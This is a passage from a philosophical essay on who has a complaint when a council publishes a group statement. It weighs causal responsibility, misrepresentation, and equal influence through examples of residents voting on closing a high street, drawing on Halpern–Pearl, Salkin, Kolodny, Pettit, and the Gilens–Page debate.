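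| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Removal test on an average | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |

The removal test ranks Eve far above Ana, while the degree of responsibility ranks Ana above Eve. The ranking is reversed even when both measures are applied to the average, so the reversal is not only due to one row describing an average and the other a vote. If Ana had stood at −3, the average would have been exactly zero, so her degree of responsibility for its being above zero is 1. Eve's degree is 0, because she pulled the average down.

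The measures differ because the removal test measures how far the result would move, in either direction, without someone, while a degree of responsibility depends on which feature of the result we want to explain. If that feature were the average being exactly +1, all five people, including Eve, would have a degree of 1, because a switch by any one of them would have changed the average.

As with influence, then, the council would have to ask about one part of a group statement at a time. Eve has a degree of 0 for the sentence supporting the closure. If the sentence about vans depended on her alone, she has a degree of 1 for that sentence.

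Some evidence suggests that people think roughly along these lines. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), a survey, reports that the degree of responsibility captures people's judgements "at a qualitative level", which is weaker than predicting the numbers they give. Gerstenberg and his co-authors studied how people assign responsibility to members of a political committee for their votes. In their model, judgements depend both on the causal role of a vote and on what it reveals about the voter's character. So if people give Ana some credit for the closure, part of that credit may be for being someone who cares about children's safety.

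### Is contribution just a way of talking?

A sceptic can accept all these definitions and still wonder what they add. The closure would have passed without Ana's vote, and calling her vote a "contribution" doesn't change that. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* makes this objection to Goldman. It accepts that every vote for the winner contributes, but doubts that this matters morally.

Brennan and Sayre-McCord support the doubt with a case about the coast guard. Seven people are on call when distress calls come in from a ship with 140 people and a boat with one. The large rescue boat needs a crew of six and the small one needs a crew of one. The seventh person should take the small rescue boat, so that all 141 people survive. But if being a cause of something good is what matters, she does better to join the other six. Even if the seven split the credit for 140 lives equally, each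 gets credit for 20, while she would get credit for only one by rescuing the person alone in the boat.

They agree with Goldman and Tuck that, in an important sense, a whole group of voters is causally responsible for a result, even when the majority is large. Their example is a person who voted for Hitler in July 1932 and later pleaded that her one vote had made no difference. Nobody should be moved by this excuse. In their view, though, she is answerable mainly for expressing an attitude through her vote and for putting her agency behind his cause, and she would have done both even if he had lost. By this reasoning, what Ana and Eve each did by voting doesn't depend on which side won.

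*Helping* may be a better word than *causing* for what Ana did. Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argued in a 2017 article, "How you can help, without making a difference", that a person can help to bring about an outcome even if no single person's act determines whether it happens. Roughly, an act can help if it could be part of what causes the outcome and if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people act in that way.

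When the residents vote at the same time, Ana's vote helps, because she doesn't know how the others will vote and the closure could still fail for lack of support. If she votes last, after three others have voted yes, the closure can no longer fail, so her vote doesn't help. The NESS test, applied to the votes alone, would count her vote as a cause in both cases.

Nefsky's condition also seems to support the right choice in the coast guard case. Once six people have boarded the large boat, its rescue is no longer at risk for lack of crew, so the seventh would help by taking the small boat but not by joining them. However, the condition makes helping depend on timing and on what was still possible, which an observer may find hard to establish. If Ana's neighbours had made up their minds weeks before the vote, it is debatable whether the closure could still have failed when she voted.

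*Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* answers the sceptic by arguing that individuals can make a difference as members of a set, not only on their own. To explain why voting can be rational, Mladenović and Vasić (2024), in *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox*, likewise build on Goldman's view that voters make a partial causal contribution when their votes aren't decisive.

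The objection is stronger against the value of contributing than against its existence. Given the rule and the votes, Ana's vote was needed to make a trio sufficient, and Eve's wasn't needed for any. If we refused to call the supporters' votes causes because each was unnecessary, we would have to say that a four-to-one vote has no causes among the votes, while a three-to-two vote has three. But the coast guard case shows that contributing in this sense does not by itself give Ana much reason to want the role. Someone who thinks she has a claim to contribute needs a further argument that contributing is valuable.

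### The duplicate that nobody read

In the examples so far, Ana's input has gone into the process that produced the result. Suppose instead that the residents write paragraphs again, and the council's software discards duplicates before passing the rest to a language model. Ana and Ben have copied the same sentences about child safety from a leaflet. Chloe and Dev support the closure because they want cleaner air. The software keeps Ben's paragraph and drops Ana's, and the group statement gives child safety and cleaner air as reasons for the closure.

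The statement matches Ana's and Ben's views equally well. Its text stays the same if the council leaves out either person's paragraph, because without Ben's, the software no longer finds a duplicate and sends Ana's to the model. The replacement test doesn't distinguish them either. If either one had sent in an objection instead, the model would have received it along with the other's paragraph on child safety. The bloc test removes both paragraphs and shows only that Ana and Ben mattered together, assuming that the model wouldn't have mentioned children anyway.

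No test that changes the inputs and compares the resulting statements can distinguish Ana from Ben, because the system would produce the same text if they swapped places. But the model received only Ben's words, so nothing Ana wrote helped produce the sentence that expresses her view.

Philosophers call this preemption. One cause brings about the outcome before a backup cause can, whereas in overdetermination both causes run their course. Chockler and Halpern discuss the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Her throw fails the but-for test for causation, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, yet she clearly broke it and he didn't. Ben is in Suzy's position and Ana is in Billy's.

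The Halpern–Pearl definition gives the right answer only if the description of the case is detailed enough. If we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, nothing distinguishes Suzy from Billy, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The same would happen if we recorded only that Ana and Ben both wrote about child safety and that the statement mentions it. To distinguish them, we also have to record whose paragraph the model read.

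Ben's paragraph then qualifies as a cause, because if we hold fixed that the model didn't read Ana's, removing his takes child safety out of the statement. The model really didn't read Ana's paragraph, so no other facts change, k is 0, and Ben's degree is 1. One might object that this situation is unrealistic, because the software would have kept Ana's paragraph if Ben's had been missing. If we rule it out for that reason, we have to suppose that Ana wrote nothing, which is one change, and Ben's degree drops to 1/2.

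Ana's degree is 0 either way. To make the statement depend on her, we could suppose that Ben had written nothing. But the definition's second condition requires the outcome to stay the same when we return other facts to what they actually were, and one of these facts is that the model didn't read her paragraph. If Ben had written nothing and the model hadn't read her paragraph, child safety wouldn't be in the statement, so Ana doesn't meet this condition.

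Fischer, in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, distinguishes cases where an outcome depends on a cause only if certain other factors stay as they actually were. In those cases, acting on the cause alone won't prevent the outcome. For example, removing Ben's paragraph wouldn't keep child safety out of the statement unless somebody also stopped the software from putting Ana's in its place.

The NESS test needs the same extra detail. If the set contains only what people wrote, Ana's paragraph is enough to get child safety into the statement whatever Ben does, so she counts as a cause. If the set must also contain the steps that lead to the statement, it is incomplete, because the model never read her paragraph.

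### Can a convention make Ana a cause?

Goldman has a reply to such cases, at least for votes. Clerks in the US Congress complete a roll call even when the result is clear long before the end. He argues that officially nobody's vote counts until everyone has voted, so the early votes don't preempt the late ones. By convention, all the votes are simultaneous and contribute equally. Brennan and Sayre-McCord think that many elections and other processes have no such convention, and that Tuck's view is better in those cases.

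The council might try to use the same argument by declaring that identical paragraphs count as a joint submission. Whether this makes Ana a cause depends on what the software does with her paragraph. A late vote in Congress goes into the official total. If the software passed on one copy marked "sent by two residents", Ana's submission would likewise change the model's input, and she would be in much the same position as the four voters, even if the note didn't change a word of the statement. If the software deletes her paragraph, her submission plays no part in the process, even though the council calls it joint.

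If the software picked at random which copy to keep, Ana would have had an even chance of being in Ben's place. Chockler and Halpern measure this kind of uncertainty by the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect, given what she knows before she acts. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as any other to have the bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if the resident whose copy survives has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other has 0, Ana and Ben could each expect 1/2 when they sent in their paragraphs. The software's log would later show which of them had the degree of 1.

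## The case that lack of representation grounds the complaint

When the software dropped Ana's paragraph and kept Ben's, the statement still expressed Ana's view. Perhaps the council owed her only that. If so, we can settle who has a complaint by comparing the published text with what each resident thinks, without finding out who influenced it.

### The argument

1. Whoever publishes a group statement speaks for every member of the group.
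2. If the statement leaves out a member's view, the publisher speaks for her falsely.
3. Speaking for someone falsely wrongs her, whatever process produced the text.
4. So a member whose view the statement leaves out has a complaint.

The original text supports closing the high street for the children's sake and lets vans in before ten. By this argument, Ana has no grounds for complaint because the text matches her view, even though the text would have been the same without her.

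Eve may have a complaint even if she influenced the text more than anyone else. The council has published "We support closing the high street to cars" in the name of five people, including her. The sentence about vans doesn't help her, because a shopkeeper who reads it might conclude that the resident who used to worry about deliveries now supports the closure.

### What is wrong with speaking for someone falsely

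In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff asked whether it is ever valid to speak for others, especially for people who are unlike the speaker or less privileged. She was writing about academics, whose positions authorise them to develop theories about other people's needs and goals.

Wendy Salkin, a philosopher at Stanford University, has since developed a general theory of the practice in *Speaking for Others* (2024). She writes about informal political representatives, people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group although nobody elected them or chose them by a similar procedure. For example, a man who goes to a council meeting to complain on his own account becomes his neighbourhood's representative, without meaning to, if the councillors take him to be speaking for all of it.

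The residents' council was elected, but not to say what these five people think. If the local paper prints the headline "Residents back closure", readers will treat the text as the residents' own view, and a disclaimer at the bottom may not stop them. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom outsiders keep treating as a group's spokesperson, even though they protest and the group doesn't see them that way either. So whether the council speaks for Eve depends partly on how readers take the text.

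Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, collects critics' charges against informal representatives. Critics say, for example, that these representatives get people's interests or circumstances wrong, or that they are "homogenizing", meaning they lead an audience to think everyone in the group agrees. In 2015, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented himself as an emissary of the entire Jewish people when he opposed the nuclear deal with Iran. The essayist David Harris Gershon objected that 52% of American Jews supported the diplomacy Netanyahu was attacking.

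Speaking for people can also limit what they can ask for later. In a speech in Atlanta in 1895, Booker T. Washington offered white southerners concessions on behalf of black Americans and said it was folly to agitate for social equality. W. E. B. Du Bois complained that the white public had been only too willing to treat Washington's terms as all that black Americans wanted. Eve faces a small version of this problem, because if the shops later ask for afternoon deliveries, an official could answer that the residents have already agreed to a ten o'clock limit.

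Salkin is mainly concerned with oppressed and marginalised groups, who often have no other representative and little chance to correct a false impression. Eve can write to the paper, so the wrong to her is less serious, but the charge of misdescribing people applies to representatives of any group.

The complaint also belongs to Eve in particular, since she is the only person the council credited with words she didn't say. In her doctoral dissertation, *Informal Political Representation*, Salkin (2018) looks for complaints that only the represented can sensibly raise, and only against their representative. Eve's complaint about the "we" seems to be one.

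Misdescription is only one of the complaints on Salkin's list. *Speaking for Others* sorts complaints by whether they concern the content of what the representative said, the procedure, or the representative's power. Failure to consult is a procedural complaint, and it could apply even to a representative who described everybody correctly. Displacement is a complaint about power. The journalist George Monbiot raised it against the singer Bono, because world leaders who treated Bono as the voice of the poor did not invite the poor to speak. Even Ana could complain of displacement if reporters stopped calling residents because they already had the statement. The argument explains why Ana has no complaint about the text, but she might have one about something else.

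### Leaving a view out and getting it wrong

Contrary to the second premise, leaving out a member's view often doesn't amount to speaking for her falsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* counts "something that is left out" among the components of representation. Suppose Ana also wants the closure because traffic noise wakes her at night. A text that mentions only children's safety leaves this out, but nobody who reads it will believe anything false about her.

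Leaving out some members' concerns can still be unfair. Critics of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the civil rights organisation Martin Luther King led, said it concentrated on voting and access to public places. Black sharecroppers could hardly afford the bus fare even after desegregation. According to Salkin, the organisation put the interests of middle-class black southerners ahead of those of the very poor. She thinks a representative has to set priorities, but that doing so becomes objectionable when it reflects or deepens an imbalance of power within the group. The sharecroppers' complaint was about how the organisation chose its priorities, and it would hold even if everything its leaders said was true.

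Eve's case is different because the text contradicts her, at least on one reading. "We" can mean all of a group together, as when five people in a lift say "We weigh 350 kilos", or each of its members, as when they say "We are over eighteen". "We support closing the high street" is false about Eve if it means that each of the five is in favour, but not if it gives the verdict of the five as a body, reached by some procedure.

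The council can remove the ambiguity with a word or two. "We all support the closure" is plainly false about her. "Most of us support the closure" is true, and readers won't assume that she is among the supporters. Her view is still missing, because readers won't learn whether the rest object or merely don't care. If the council had promised to report everyone's view, she could complain that it broke its promise, but she could no longer complain that it had attributed somebody else's opinion to her.

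This explains why losing a fair vote is usually only a disappointment. An announcement that the closure passed by four votes to one doesn't present Eve's view as the group's, but it doesn't attribute the majority's view to her either. The decision may bind her without implying that she agrees with it. The problem arises when the council turns the vote into a statement and writes "We support". Many people who agree to a procedure understand "we" in the collective sense, so a participant who knew how the council would use the word has a weaker complaint. However, readers who didn't take part may not know how the council came to say "we".

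The council can avoid wronging Eve by stating her position correctly, as in "One of us opposes it because the shops would lose their deliveries." The vaguer "Some members worry about deliveries" still counts her as a supporter. The council could also publish two texts, one from the four supporters and one from Eve. Salkin notes that a group can have any number of informal representatives, and she considers this an advantage because they can voice competing views within the group.

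Eve can't reasonably ask for more than this. If every participant had a claim to a statement that matched her view, the council would wrong somebody whenever two people disagreed, whatever it wrote. But it can avoid misdescribing either Ana or Eve. The argument therefore supports a claim not to be misrepresented much better than it supports a claim to be represented.

The third premise also needs an exception. If Eve had authorised the statement in advance, she could hardly say afterwards that the council had wronged her simply by publishing it. Salkin argues that a representative has more discretion if the group has authorised them, and that only an authorised representative has the power to make concessions on the group's behalf. So the history of the text can be relevant, but Eve's agreement would matter because it was a form of consent, whether or not it affected the wording.

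With these repairs, the argument is that publishing a statement as a member's own view wrongs her if she rejects the view and hasn't agreed to be spoken for in that way. Eve has a complaint if readers can reasonably take "we" to include her.

### Kolodny's objections to an interest in correspondence

A defender of representation might keep the stronger claim, that Eve has an interest in the group's statement agreeing with her. Niko Kolodny's 2014 article on democracy gives several reasons to doubt that people have an interest in political decisions agreeing with them, or at least that such an interest could justify giving them a vote.

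The first is that we may have no general interest in having our desires satisfied. In an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), someone meets a stranger with a serious illness and strongly wants him to recover. He recovers much later, when she has forgotten him. Her desire has been satisfied, but it is hard to believe that her life has gone any better. If Eve wants a street in another country to stay open to cars, she is in much the same position. She may have an interest in deliveries to a shop she depends on, but she would have that interest even if she had mistakenly voted for the closure.

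The best reply is to narrow the interest. A statement published in Eve's name concerns her own life in a way that the stranger's recovery does not. Neighbours will decide how to treat her partly by what they think she stands for, and shopkeepers may blame her for the closure. She can care about this without having a general interest in getting her desires satisfied.

Kolodny's second objection is that correspondence doesn't require a person to have any influence. Officials could poll a random sample, or ask a sibling of hers who always agrees with her, and then do what she would have wanted. If correspondence were all that mattered, nobody outside the sample would have reason to mind not having a vote.

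This is a serious objection to correspondence as a defence of democracy, but it is less damaging to an argument about statements. The defender of that argument already holds that influence is irrelevant, and can accept that a statement based on a sample or a sibling's report might represent Eve perfectly well. A useful condition comes from Salkin, who thinks it matters that institutions express our interests "because they are our interests" and not by chance. A lucky guess would not meet this condition, but a sibling's report could, since officials would be responding to good evidence of what Eve thinks.

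A sample is less useful for finding unusual views. If one person in a hundred holds a view, a random sample of a hundred people from a large town has about a 37% chance of missing it. The statement might then describe the majority correctly and leave out Eve's reason. This is a practical reason for the council to ask everybody, but it doesn't show that Eve has a claim to be asked when the council already knows her view. If we think the council should still have asked her, accurate representation can't be the only thing it owes her.

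The third objection is that Eve can create the match herself by changing her mind. If what she lacks is agreement between her view and the statement, it doesn't matter which one changes, and it might be easier for her to change her view than for the council to rewrite the text.

One reply is that people can't believe things at will, but Eve might be able to persuade herself over a few months. A better reply is that when a report misdescribes a person, it is the report that should change. If a newspaper mistakenly calls somebody a vegetarian, she could make the story true by giving up meat, but the editor would still owe her a correction. Likewise, if the statement misdescribes Eve, the council should change the statement. If Ana convinces Eve to change her mind, there is no longer anything to correct, which seems right. So the statement should be compared with Eve's view at the time of publication,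 which may no longer match her original paragraph.

All three replies rely on the text being about Eve. They don't show that she has an interest in the group agreeing with her. If the council writes "Four of us support the closure and one of us opposes it", she has no further claim on the wording, although she may still hate the result.

### Minorities that always lose

This looks too quick when the same people lose every time. Suppose the council puts a new question to the five residents each month. Eve's vote counts as much as anyone's, but she loses ten times in a row. If everyone were equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this would be about one in 113,000, so a more likely explanation is that the other four share interests or loyalties that she doesn't. Each month the council publishes an accurate report that includes her dissent, so nobody has misdescribed her. Still, many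 people would think her complaint amounts to more than ten separate disappointments.

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, discusses minorities of this kind in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argues that a just society must treat its members' interests as equally important, and that its members must be able to see that it does. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and each tends to judge from their own experience and in their own favour. Giving everyone an equal say publicly treats them as equals despite this disagreement. An equal vote no longer achieves this for a minority that nearly always loses, because its members live in a society shaped by others and can't see their own interests being advanced on equal terms. Christiano thinks that this weakens democracy's authority over them. This can happen even when the majority means well, because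 the majority will still act on its own idea of what is good for everyone.

On this account, the complaint is mostly about how people's interests fare over time. The minority has a complaint because its equal formal power fails to secure equal treatment.

Others think that the members of such a minority do have less power. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, test the idea on an imaginary jurisdiction with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters, who regularly vote on whether to keep white supremacy. All the white voters always vote yes and all the black voters always vote no, so no individual ever has any chance of being decisive. Theorists who separate power from luck would say that each black voter is unlucky but just as powerful as each white voter.

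Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, disagreed in two 2021 articles. He argued that a person has more power if others are disposed to act with her to achieve what she wants, even if she has no power over them. He called this the power of numbers. A member of a lasting majority has it, because most other people will probably support whatever she comes to support. On this view, the black voters' complaint is about unequal power after all.

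Abizadeh also proposed a measure on which a vote can be partly effective without being decisive. Among five voters, a vote on the winning side scores 1 if that side has three votes, 3/4 if it has four and 3/5 if it has five. A losing vote scores 0. In the four-to-one vote for closing the high street, Ana's vote therefore scores 3/4 and Eve's scores 0.

These scores describe the votes they actually cast, but power also depends on what would have happened if they had voted differently. Ana scored 3/4 by voting yes, but if she had voted no and nobody else had changed, she would have lost and scored 0. Eve scored 0 by voting no, but would have been one of five and scored 3/5 if she had voted yes. The small gap between 3/4 and 3/5 exists only because Eve would have made the winning side larger. With three million voters, one extra vote makes practically no difference to the score, so Ingham and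 Kolodny conclude that the white and black voters are almost exactly equal in power.

To get a large difference, we would have to suppose that if one white voter had voted no, the other white voters would have too. Ingham and Kolodny call this a backtracking counterfactual, because it changes the past events that led to the vote as well as the vote itself. They think it has no place in a measure of power. In one of their examples, Jones prays for rain on exactly the mornings when rain is forecast. If he hadn't prayed, the forecast would have been dry, so it probably wouldn't have rained. If we allowed backtracking, we would have to say that Jones can make it rain.

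In another example, a boss threatens to sack anyone who votes for a union if the union loses the vote, and nobody votes for it. We might reason that a worker would have voted yes only if there had been no threat, and that without the threat the others would have voted yes too and the union would have won. It would be a cruel joke to tell her that she therefore had the power, together with the others, to bring in the union.

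Without backtracking, a member of a minority can even have more power than a member of the majority. Suppose Chloe and Dev always oppose Eve, while Ana and Ben vote together, siding with Eve 20% of the time and with Chloe and Dev 80% of the time. If Eve votes as she wishes, she wins only when Ana and Ben join her, as one of three winners, so her expected score is 0.2. If she voted the other way, her vote would be decisive 20% of the time and would make the winning side unanimous 80% of the time, so her expected score would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/5 = 0.68. When Dev votes as he wishes, he is one of four winners 80% of the time, so his expected score is 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. If he voted Eve's way, it would be 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.15.

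| Expected score | Voting for what Eve wants | Voting against it |
|---|---|---|
| Eve | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Dev | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Eve scores higher whichever way the two of them vote, although Dev wins far more often. Ingham and Kolodny show that this holds whenever the chance that Ana and Ben side with Eve is above 3/23, or about 13%. The example shows that someone can lose more often without having less power. But it depends on Ana and Ben being swing voters, so it doesn't describe a minority that has no hope of winning.

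Ingham and Kolodny also object to Abizadeh's treatment of political eccentrics. Abizadeh doesn't want to compensate libertarians or Bolsheviks for being outnumbered, so he defines lasting minorities by social position, such as race, language or class, rather than by opinion. Ingham and Kolodny reply that, if we allow backtracking, a Bolshevik whose opponents always vote against whatever his party supports would be outnumbered however he voted. They see no good reason to allow backtracking for minorities defined by social position but not for him.

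### Outcomes or power

Ingham and Kolodny do not deny that the black voters have a complaint. They mention three other things it could be about, without deciding between them: the black voters' preferences repeatedly go unsatisfied, the policies subordinate them, or the white voters have more power as a group than the black voters do. The white voters could have defeated the policy by all voting no, while the black voters could not have changed the result however they voted.

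Unsatisfied preferences alone don't fully explain the complaint. A Bolshevik in a prosperous town may lose every vote for forty years, and most people would think him disappointed but not wronged. The black voters are worse off because of what they lose each time. Ten defeats over the colour of the benches would give Eve little to complain about, but ten that each cut off deliveries she needed would give her a lot.

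The black voters' complaint may not rest only on outcomes. Suppose the white majority began voting for fair laws, but the black voters still could not win anything without its support. Their lives would be much better, but they might reasonably object to depending on the majority's goodwill. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that power between groups may matter in its own right in societies with a history of injustice between those groups. The black voters would then have a complaint about power that Eve lacks, unless her isolation also results from such a history.

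Neither complaint is about being spoken for falsely. The black voters would gain very little if officials announced each result with an accurate account of why a third of the electorate had voted no. The council could report Eve's dissent perfectly every month and still make decisions that deprive her of the deliveries she needs. Her complaint would then have to be about the decisions themselves, or about who gets to make them.

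## The case that lack of influence grounds the complaint

A complaint about who makes the decisions doesn't depend on how well the council describes anybody. Suppose the council had settled on closing the high street before it asked the residents, and the official who wrote the statement never opened their paragraphs. The text supports the closure because children would be safer, which is exactly what Ana thinks. She could still say that the council ignored her, and argue as follows:

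1. An organiser ignores a participant if her input makes no difference to how he reaches the result.
2. If the statement would have matched her view whatever she had said, the match doesn't change this.
3. An organiser who asks for a participant's opinion and then ignores it wrongs her.
4. So a participant whose input made no difference has a complaint, even if the statement matches her view.

### The agreeable dictator and the unread paragraph

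The natural test of whether lack of influence grounds the complaint is Kolodny's example of a dictator who happens to choose what one of his subjects favours. Suppose a mayor who rules the town alone closes the high street because he likes quiet. Ana is pleased, but he would have closed it even if she had begged him not to. Most people would think she can object to living under such a mayor, however often she agrees with him.

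Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, would say that Ana can object even if the mayor listens to her. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defends the republican view that a person lacks freedom when somebody else can interfere at will in her basic choices, whether or not they do. In his example, an employer who could sack a worker for speaking out at election time lets her say what she likes, but she still speaks only with the employer's permission. In the same way, a mayor who does whatever Ana advises gives her plenty of influence but can withdraw it at any time.

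The dictator example doesn't test lack of influence on its own, though, because the dictator has all the influence that Ana lacks. If a landslip had closed the street, she would have had no influence on that either, and nobody would have wronged her. Her objection may be that the mayor decides and she doesn't, which compares her influence with his.

The unread paragraph avoids this problem, but it comes in two versions. In one, the council's website loses what Ana sent. The statement would have been the same whatever she had written, so the argument correctly implies that she has a complaint. In the other, the software drops her paragraph because it duplicates Ben's. No model reads her words here either, but if she had written something different, the software would have passed it on. The match therefore depended on what she wrote, so by the first premise the council didn't ignore her. Anyone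 who thinks it did must have something other than influence in mind, perhaps that somebody should have read her paragraph.

### Democracy by coincidence

Political scientists have been arguing for over a decade about a real case like this. In "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page asked whether the US government does what average citizens want because they want it. They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes covered by national polls between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the economic elite. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and whether the change happened within four years.

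Gilens and Page found that average citizens' support, taken alone, predicted policy well. On a scale of support from 0 to 1, its coefficient was 0.64, so moving from the bottom to the top raised the predicted chance of adoption by 64 percentage points. But average and well-off citizens mostly want the same things (their support had a correlation of 0.78 across the issues), so Gilens and Page put both groups and the interest groups into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others fixed. The coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, while it was 0.76 for the well-off and 0.56 for the interest groups. A change that one in five of the well-off supported had about an 18% chance of happening, against 45% for a change that four in five supported.

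On this evidence, average citizens often get the policies they want, but only because richer citizens or organised interests want them too. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, goes further and describes the United States as technically an oligarchy. She connects the finding to Kolodny's distinction, since these citizens have correspondence without influence. Her other example is Greece in 2015, where voters elected a party that opposed austerity, but it then enacted the austerity policies they had rejected, so choosing the government did not let them decide its policy.

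Critics reexamined the same data. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reported in "When Do the Rich Win?" (2017) that majorities of middle-income people and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 issues, or about 90%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a gap that could easily be chance with so few issues. Omar Bashir had used simulations in 2015 to argue that the original regression could greatly understate the influence of people in the middle. That year, Peter Enns also pointed out that income groups can differ in how strongly they support policies and still rank them in much the same order, so a government that followed either group would often adopt about the same policies.

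The 53% measures success, which is poor evidence of influence, though it is hard to square with a government that simply obeys the rich. If interest groups settled all 185 issues and sided with each income group about half the time, the rich and the middle would win about equally often without influencing anything. Counting majorities also treats an issue as a disagreement when 51% of one group and 49% of the other are in favour. In a later reply to critics, reproduced on the Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page accepted that some of the critiques were "sensible" but maintained that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence" on what their government does. The regression is probably too fragile to establish a figure as close to zero as 0.03, and it is still unclear how much influence the middle has.

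The dispute supports the second premise whoever is right about the numbers. If policy did follow the rich alone, telling everyone else that they usually like the results would be a poor answer. However, the regression estimates what happens when a whole income group changes its mind, so it resembles a bloc test. No single voter, whether in the middle or at the 90th percentile, could have changed policy. The finding, if correct, would be troubling because one group has influence and the other doesn't.

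### The majority's complaint

The argument goes wrong if "makes no difference" means that the participant had no marginal influence. Suppose the statement lists every distinct reason, and 99 of 100 residents give the same reason while the last gives another. Each of the 99 could complain, even though the list includes their reason, but the last resident could not. If a second person joined her, as Fay joined Eve, both could complain.

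The council also could do little to satisfy such complaints. If the five residents vote by majority and split four to one, nobody is decisive. If Ben changes sides, the vote becomes three to two, which makes Ana, Chloe and Dev decisive but not Ben or Eve. At most three of the five can be decisive at once, so a fair majority vote always leaves at least two who are not. It is therefore implausible that every resident has a claim on the council to be decisive.

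Requiring only contributory influence would avoid this problem, but the requirement is too weak. Ana and Eve both have such influence as soon as the council counts their votes, so by this standard the council wrongs neither of them, while the website that lost a paragraph is still at fault. But if the council counted Eve's vote at a thousandth of everybody else's, she would add some weight to her side and yet would plainly have been cheated.

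### From absolute to equal influence

In his 2014 article, Kolodny argued that nobody has a claim to decisiveness as such, because democracy almost never provides it. If a million other voters are each equally likely to vote either way, the chance that they tie exactly, so that one more voter would decide the outcome, is about 1 in 1,250. If each of them instead has a 51% chance of favouring the same side, the chance of a tie drops to about 1 in 10⁹⁰. A person who loses the right to vote in such a country therefore loses practically no chance of deciding anything. If the state owed her decisiveness, a democracy would fail her almost as completely as a dictatorship does.

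Yet taking away Eve's vote does wrong her, and Kolodny explains why by appealing to equal influence instead of absolute influence. He holds that everyone subject to a decision should have as much opportunity as anyone else for "informed, autonomous influence" over it. If the mayor decides alone, the mayor's greater influence makes Eve the mayor's inferior, which gives her a complaint she would not have if she had as much opportunity as everyone else.

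For voting procedures, Kolodny counts two people's influence as equal when their votes would have the same chance of being decisive if every pattern of other votes were equally likely. By this test, Ana and Eve have equal influence under majority rule. The resident whose paragraph the website lost did not have equal influence, because nothing she wrote could have affected the outcome, whatever the others did.

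For written opinions, the council can use the replacement test by switching each person's position by the same amount. Suppose the system gives Dev's position double weight because he writes well. The average becomes (2 + 2 + 2 + 4 − 3)/6, or about 1.17, instead of 1. Switching Dev to −3 would move the average by 1.67, while switching Ana to −3 would move it by 0.83. The extra weight brings the statement closer to Ana's view, but she can still object that Dev counted twice.

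| Case | Complaint if the claim is to marginal influence | Complaint if the claim is to equal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, one of four who win a majority vote | yes | no |
| Eve, whom the four outvote | yes | no |
| Eve, the only one to give a reason on a list | no | no |
| Ana, in an average that counts Dev twice | no | yes |
| A resident whose paragraph the website lost | yes | yes |

The right-hand column is much more believable. It also treats Ana and Eve alike in a fair vote, even though only one of them is content.

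Kolodny's reason for equality applies less strongly to some group statements than to laws. He objects to unequal power mainly when it is "untempered", or not softened. As Pettit explains, power is tempered if, for example, it is brief, covers few matters or is easy to escape. A resident can decline to take part in a single exercise about one street, and Dev's double weight in it hardly makes him her superior. If the council then closes the street because of the statement, she can't escape the closure, so the inequality matters more.

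### Does a lottery wrong anyone?

An aggregator that gives nobody any influence gives everybody equal influence. The council would do this if it tossed a coin to choose between a text for the closure and a text against it. It could instead draw one of the five names from a hat and follow that person's opinion. The table compares both methods with majority rule, again assuming that each resident is equally likely to be for or against the closure.

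| Procedure | Chance that changing one's vote changes the outcome | Chance of getting the outcome one voted for |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drawing one resident | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Majority rule | 0.375 | 0.6875 |

All three procedures treat the residents equally, so equality can't be the reason for preferring a vote to a coin. The residents would have to appeal to something else, such as getting their way more often.

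Nor does the coin make anyone inferior to anyone else, because Eve can't point to a person who had more influence than she did. If the council had announced the toss beforehand and asked for no opinions, it is hard to see whom it would have wronged. People settle small matters this way without resentment. (Publishing the winning text as what "we" think would be another matter, since the coin knows nothing about what they think.)

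But suppose the council invited all five to write paragraphs, let them believe that the text would depend on what they wrote, and then tossed the coin. All five would have a complaint, even though their influence was equal. They would also have a complaint if the council threw away all five paragraphs unread and published a text it had already written. So participants have a claim to more than equal influence. The invitation also matters, because asking people for their opinions in order to write a statement gives them reason to expect that those opinions will have some effect on it. The council can fail to meet that expectation for everyone at once.

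This helps to explain why the tiny chance that one vote will decide a large election doesn't excuse a sham consultation. Election officials still count each vote by the rule they announced, whereas the sham consultation has no rule under which the paragraphs count.

### Pettit's tough-luck test

Pettit thinks Kolodny's formal version of equal influence is easy to satisfy. It treats every pattern of votes as equally likely, so a country can meet it even if a standing minority has little real influence or politicians draw constituency boundaries to suit themselves. Kolodny admits the assumption is unrealistic, and he leaves open whether a state needs equal influence at all if enough other conditions restrain its officials.

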